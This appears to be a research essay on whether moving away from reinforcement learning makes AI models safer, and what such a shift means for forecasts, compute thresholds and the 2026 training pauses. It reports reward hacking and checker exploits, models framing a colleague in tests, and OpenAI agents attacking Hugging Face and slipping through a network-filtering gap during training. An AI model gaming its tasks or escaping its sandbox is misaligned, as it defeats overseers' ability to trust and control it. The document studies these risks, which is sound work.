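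Using SFT to make reasoning models safer has had mixed results. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared several safety datasets and found that only one, STAR-1, improved safety across all categories of harm. Others made little difference or did damage, and even STAR-1 lowered scores on GPQA Diamond. The researchers recommend RL instead. But the paper is mainly about whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it games its own tasks. RLVR could well preserve refusals while making models more likely to game their tasks.

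### Safety through pretraining data

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by many kinds of people, including fraudsters and nurses. Later training, or the prompt alone, determines which character the model plays for the user. Much of the pretraining text about AI systems is fiction and warnings in which they turn on people, and that may shape the character the model plays when someone addresses it as an AI.

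In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects without removing them.

That is a large change for a method that needs no reward, and it also shows that a model can learn bad behaviour from next-token prediction alone. But the models were small by current standards, and a score of 9% is still too high for an agent that acts thousands of times a day. The bigger doubt is whether the benefit would survive the amount of RL that frontier models now get. On the hard task in the table, for example, good pretraining could make the exploit ten times rarer at the start, at 0.1%, which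 is as rare as honest solutions. RL at the same setting would still raise the exploit rate to about 11%.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, labels bad examples or adds commentary that puts them in a moral context, rather than removing them. Dearnaley promotes this approach. The labels are a form of conditional training and build on the quality tags that Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried in 2023. Dearnaley reports that in both studies, safety training worked clearly better during pretraining than afterwards, and that teaching both good and bad behaviour worked better than hiding the bad.

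His conclusion that this may have basically solved the problem of giving AI the right aims goes much too far. He acknowledges that a model's behaviour becomes uncertain in situations unlike any in its training, which an agent doing new kinds of work would meet. Correcting a fault would also mean editing the data and pretraining again, although he suggests testing each correction by fine-tuning first. The two pretraining studies both support a more modest conclusion, that text about bad behaviour does harm when it describes what AIs are like and can help when it is clearly labelled.

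Developers can combine RL with other methods. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading during RL, but does not say how much each contributed.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether avoiding RL makes a model safer, researchers would have to compare models that are equally capable and differ only in how they got there. A workable design could look like this:

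1. Start from one base model whose pretraining data contain no text from RL-trained models.
2. Train one copy with RL. Train a second by midtraining and SFT on solutions from people, or from models that never had RL. Train a third by filtered fine-tuning on its own attempts, with the same checker as the RL copy.
3. Save the RL copy at intervals, and compare each of the others with the version that matches its score on new tasks.
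4. Repeat everything with a checker that models can exploit and with a repaired one.
5. Measure how often each model exploits a new environment, how it behaves on unrelated tests of misalignment, and how often a monitor reading its reasoning catches a known exploit.

All the copies should get the same instruction training beforehand, which would remove the main weakness of the DeepSeek comparison. Each model would also need about 1,200 attempts to distinguish an exploit rate of 1% from one of 2% at two standard errors. Doing several training runs of each kind matters even more, because the two 7B Olmo runs, which differed only in their random seed, framed a colleague 65% and 39% of the time.

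The second copy would be the hardest to make, because good demonstrations of long tasks with tools come almost entirely from models that have had RL. These are also the tasks where reward hacking does the most harm. A first version could use an early RL checkpoint and modest coding tasks, but the results might not carry over to frontier models.

The third copy would distinguish between two explanations that existing studies do not separate. If it exploits tasks as often as the RL copy when the checker is faulty, and neither does so when the checker is sound, then the cause is selecting by a bad score, and avoiding RL would not help much. If the RL copy is worse even with the repaired checker, then something in RL itself makes models less safe, which would be a reason to prefer other methods at the same level of capability.

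## What would a shift away from reinforcement learning change for forecasts and rules?

A developer who relied on methods other than RL could change how fast AI improves, what each answer costs and who can get the same capability, whether or not those methods are safer. The effects depend on whether gains from these methods replace RL's gains, add to them or run out early.

### A forecast that counts only RL compute

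Suppose a developer's best model scores 100 on some index of capability. The score rose by 10 points in the past year, while the developer's RL compute grew tenfold. RL actually supplied 6 of those points and other methods supplied 4, but a forecaster who tracks only RL compute credits it with all 10:

predicted score = 100 + 10 × log₁₀(RL compute / today's RL compute)

The next two years could go like this:

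| What happens to gains from other methods | Growth in RL compute | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replace RL, supplying 10 points a year | None | 100 | 120 |
| They add to RL, supplying 8 points a year on top of RL's 6 | 100-fold | 120 | 128 |
| They run out, supplying 4 points in the first year and none in the second | 100-fold | 120 | 116 |

If other methods replace RL, a forecaster who tracks RL compute will see it stay flat and predict no progress, even though models are improving as fast as before. The cost per answer depends on the replacement. A sampling method adds compute to every answer, a larger base model makes every token more expensive, and fine-tuning on better examples leaves the cost per token unchanged. Access also depends on the replacement. Any group with a downloaded model can use a fine-tuning recipe or a sampler, but better pretraining mostly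 helps companies that can afford to pretrain large models.

If gains from other methods add to those from RL, progress will be faster than forecast, and developers who already have good RL pipelines will benefit most. The cost of a given result could also fall, because a better base model may need fewer tokens or attempts to reach it.

If gains from methods other than RL run out, the forecast is too high. Progress would then depend on RL, which becomes expensive to scale once it uses as much compute as pretraining. Smaller developers would catch up on the gains from the exhausted methods, while further progress would come from companies with large training budgets or enough hardware to generate very long answers.

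### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence about which case applies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's base models on a fixed set of held-out data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began solving open problems in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically assign the correct next token probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

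Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. A forecast based on RL might have been reasonably accurate until the end of 2025, but it would have missed the improvement in pretraining that followed. OpenAI kept using RL in 2026, so the gains from pretraining seem to have added to those from RL.

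The acceleration could also come from a backlog of improvements that will soon run out. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this reading, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining, fixed the problem and applied its accumulated improvements together. The steep line would flatten once the backlog was gone. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing the research, which fits either reading.

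According to thezvi, Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a new tokenizer can shift the loss per token even if the model's ability stays the same.

A forecast depends heavily on which trend line it uses. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the old one. The recent rate is based on less than a year of data from one company.

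Published forecasts already avoid the invented forecaster's mistake. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used AI's effect on engineers' speed to estimate how much "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods, a fully automated coder would need. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

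Measuring the overall pace of progress doesn't require dividing the credit between RL and everything else. But a forecast that extends a recent burst will still be too high if part of that burst came from one-off gains. Naam offers some evidence for caution in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's benchmark implied.

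### Handing others a better starting point

Someone who finds a strong non-RL method in order to avoid RL also gives other developers a better model to train with RL. Some of them will do so, and a discovery meant to make AI safer could therefore speed up RL instead of replacing it. This is an externality, because the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

How much this matters depends on how far the gains overlap:

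overlap = gain from the method alone + gain from RL alone − gain from both

If a method's gain overlaps entirely with RL's, developers who use RL get nothing from the method. Power sampling came close to this on the one RL-trained model that Ji and colleagues tested, where about nine of its ten points on MATH500 overlapped with RL's gain. Publishing a better sampler of that kind would mostly help people who can't or won't use RL.

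By contrast, the evidence suggests that gains from pretraining and midtraining mostly survive RL or even grow after it. When Runwal and colleagues added science data to midtraining, the advantage was 1.5 points before RL and 11 points afterwards. The overlap was about −9.5 points, so the method was worth far more to a developer who used RL than to one who didn't. Akter and colleagues found a less extreme result, with most of the advantage from early reasoning data surviving RL. The externality argument is therefore strong for better base models but weak for sampling methods that make a model favour its likelier answers.

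The argument also assumes that the method spreads. If its developer kept it secret, nobody else could use it to avoid RL. The leading companies already work on pretraining and RL together, so they might find the same method within months. In that case, a safety researcher's discovery would add little to the total risk, though it might help smaller developers catch up.

Rules can create a similar problem by restricting one stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a limit on pretraining would let companies keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If the limit ended or someone stole the algorithms, progress could jump. A ban on RL alone could have the same effect, because developers could improve their base models during the ban and apply RL to all of them afterwards. Larsen and colleagues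 still favour a pretraining limit, because they think the time gained could outweigh the faster progress later.

### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026, which might seem to offer a test of how much progress depends on RL.

OpenAI began interrupting its RL training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer.

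On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run used a gap in network filtering to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the pause applied only to internal work and left ChatGPT and the public API running. OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training.

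According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Before that, it had teams of agents search for ways out of its research systems, and they found several previously unknown flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training.

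OpenAI released new models soon after the pauses. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November. These releases don't show that OpenAI could do without RL, because it had trained models with RL before each pause and resumed afterwards. A model released in November could have received all the RL training OpenAI had planned for it, a few weeks late.

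Even a perfect record of the pauses would show very little, because two weeks is too short. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated for the period since April 2024, frontier capability rises by about 0.027 units in two weeks. On a benchmark where the model scores near 50%, with the steepness of s = 3 used earlier, that is about 2 percentage points. If RL supplied half of the progress, stopping it would reduce that gain by 1 point. A test with 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise.

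The pauses also changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of stopping RL. In September, OpenAI paused evaluations and tool use along with RL, and in August its researchers could continue other work while the main RL runs were paused. Nobody continued RL on a matching model for comparison.

The new safeguards may eventually slow RL more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. If a developer's total compute were fixed, it could run about 17% fewer RL attempts throughout the year, whereas a two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. Progress would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of attempts, because RL's gains grow slowly with compute.

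Anthropic later delayed pretraining instead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. This delay can't be used to test pretraining's contribution either, because a new base model normally takes months to reach users, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

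Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic released two models on 9 November, so customers would have noticed no interruption. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably occurred. But a regulator enforcing such a pause would need to know which training runs were active, and company announcements can't establish that.

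### What a compute threshold misses

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The law's explanatory text counts compute used for fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other work meant to make the model more capable before deployment, so RL counts too. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts fine-tuning and RL. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

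A developer's compute would therefore still count after a shift from RL to pretraining. But some methods produce a large gain with very little training compute. If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the RL run for Olmo 3.1, at about 150,000 GPU-hours, would use 2.2 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of the EU threshold. Alibaba's on-policy distillation, at 1,800 GPU-hours, would use 2.6 × 10²¹, or 0.03%. Both would count, but neither would push a model over the threshold unless it was already very close. Neither law lists the compute that another company used to train a teacher model, although the teacher may supply most of the student's gain.

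Neither count includes the compute a model uses to answer questions after release. When a developer trains a model on power-sampled answers, the EU count includes the compute used to generate the answers and train on them. It doesn't include the compute used when someone runs the same sampler to answer a question, even if each answer takes 130 times the usual compute.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, widen the gap. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 30 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. Someone who downloads it can add a better sampler or harness without any training. If they fine-tune it, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat them as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10²⁴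 operations here. Almost any low-compute recipe would stay far below that. Under SB 53, a fine-tuned copy of a model already above 10²⁶ operations appears to remain above that threshold, but a smaller model does not cross it by improving through sampling.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of business users. It would first have to notice that the model had improved, which is harder if the improvement comes from software that users run on their own machines.

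Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity (e raised to the pretraining loss) and other measurements. A perplexity limit would reflect better data and algorithms even when compute stays the same, but it would miss much of the improvement that comes after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*, that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering perplexity.

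| Change to a model | Training-compute count | Limit on pretraining loss | Test of the finished system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on more text | Registers it | Registers it | Registers the gain |
| Better pretraining data, same compute | Misses it | Registers it | Registers the gain |
| More RL | Registers it | Misses it | Registers the gain |
| Imitating a stronger model | Registers only a little compute | Misses it | Registers the gain |
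| A new sampler or harness | Misses it | Misses it | Registers the gain only if testers use it |

Larsen and colleagues also show how a company could cheat on perplexity. If a very capable model never produced the letter Z, it would give zero probability to some of the test text, and its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot this, but detecting subtler versions could require access to the training code and data, and perhaps further training to recover abilities that the company had hidden. Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Microsoft could report a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer.

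Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on pretraining would not stop progress. A limit on RL also would not stop a developer from improving its base models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would combine risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on the pace of development, instead of depending on one measure. The legislation would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies. They could see whether a company had moved its effort from RL to distillation or a new sampler, but they could not see what users did with downloaded weights.

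### Expensive answers and cheap recipes

A capability that requires a lot of compute per answer can't immediately reach everyone. Suppose one method costs $1 million in training and then $0.01 per answer, while another needs no training but costs $0.50 per answer. For a service that gives a billion answers, the first method would cost $11 million and the second $500 million. The service would probably choose the first, or use the second only for its hardest questions.

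The expensive sampler is cheaper overall for someone who needs only a few answers. Ten thousand answers cost $5,000 with the sampler and more than $1 million with the training method. High inference cost therefore limits mass use much more than it limits a government laboratory, a criminal group or a company with one valuable problem. A regulator that looks only at how widely people use a capability could miss its most dangerous users.

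The provider of a hosted model can see from its records when a customer requests thousands of times the usual compute, and can refuse or ask questions. It can't do this when someone runs downloaded weights, though that person still has to pay for the hardware and wait for the result.

Once someone publishes the data and settings for a cheap training recipe, others can repeat the training and share the new weights, and later users pay only the ordinary cost of each answer. The original developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Most of the cheap recipes with large gains still depend on outputs from a strong teacher model, so one way a provider can slow the spread is to restrict access to those outputs. That restriction becomes less effective as soon as someone publishes a large set of them.

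The protection from high inference costs may also be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a 50-fold cost difference would disappear in about two years. Distillation could remove it sooner, as it did for power sampling in Tomihari and Sato's experiment. A developer with enough hardware can run the search once, and everyone who downloads the resulting model can use it without repeating the search.
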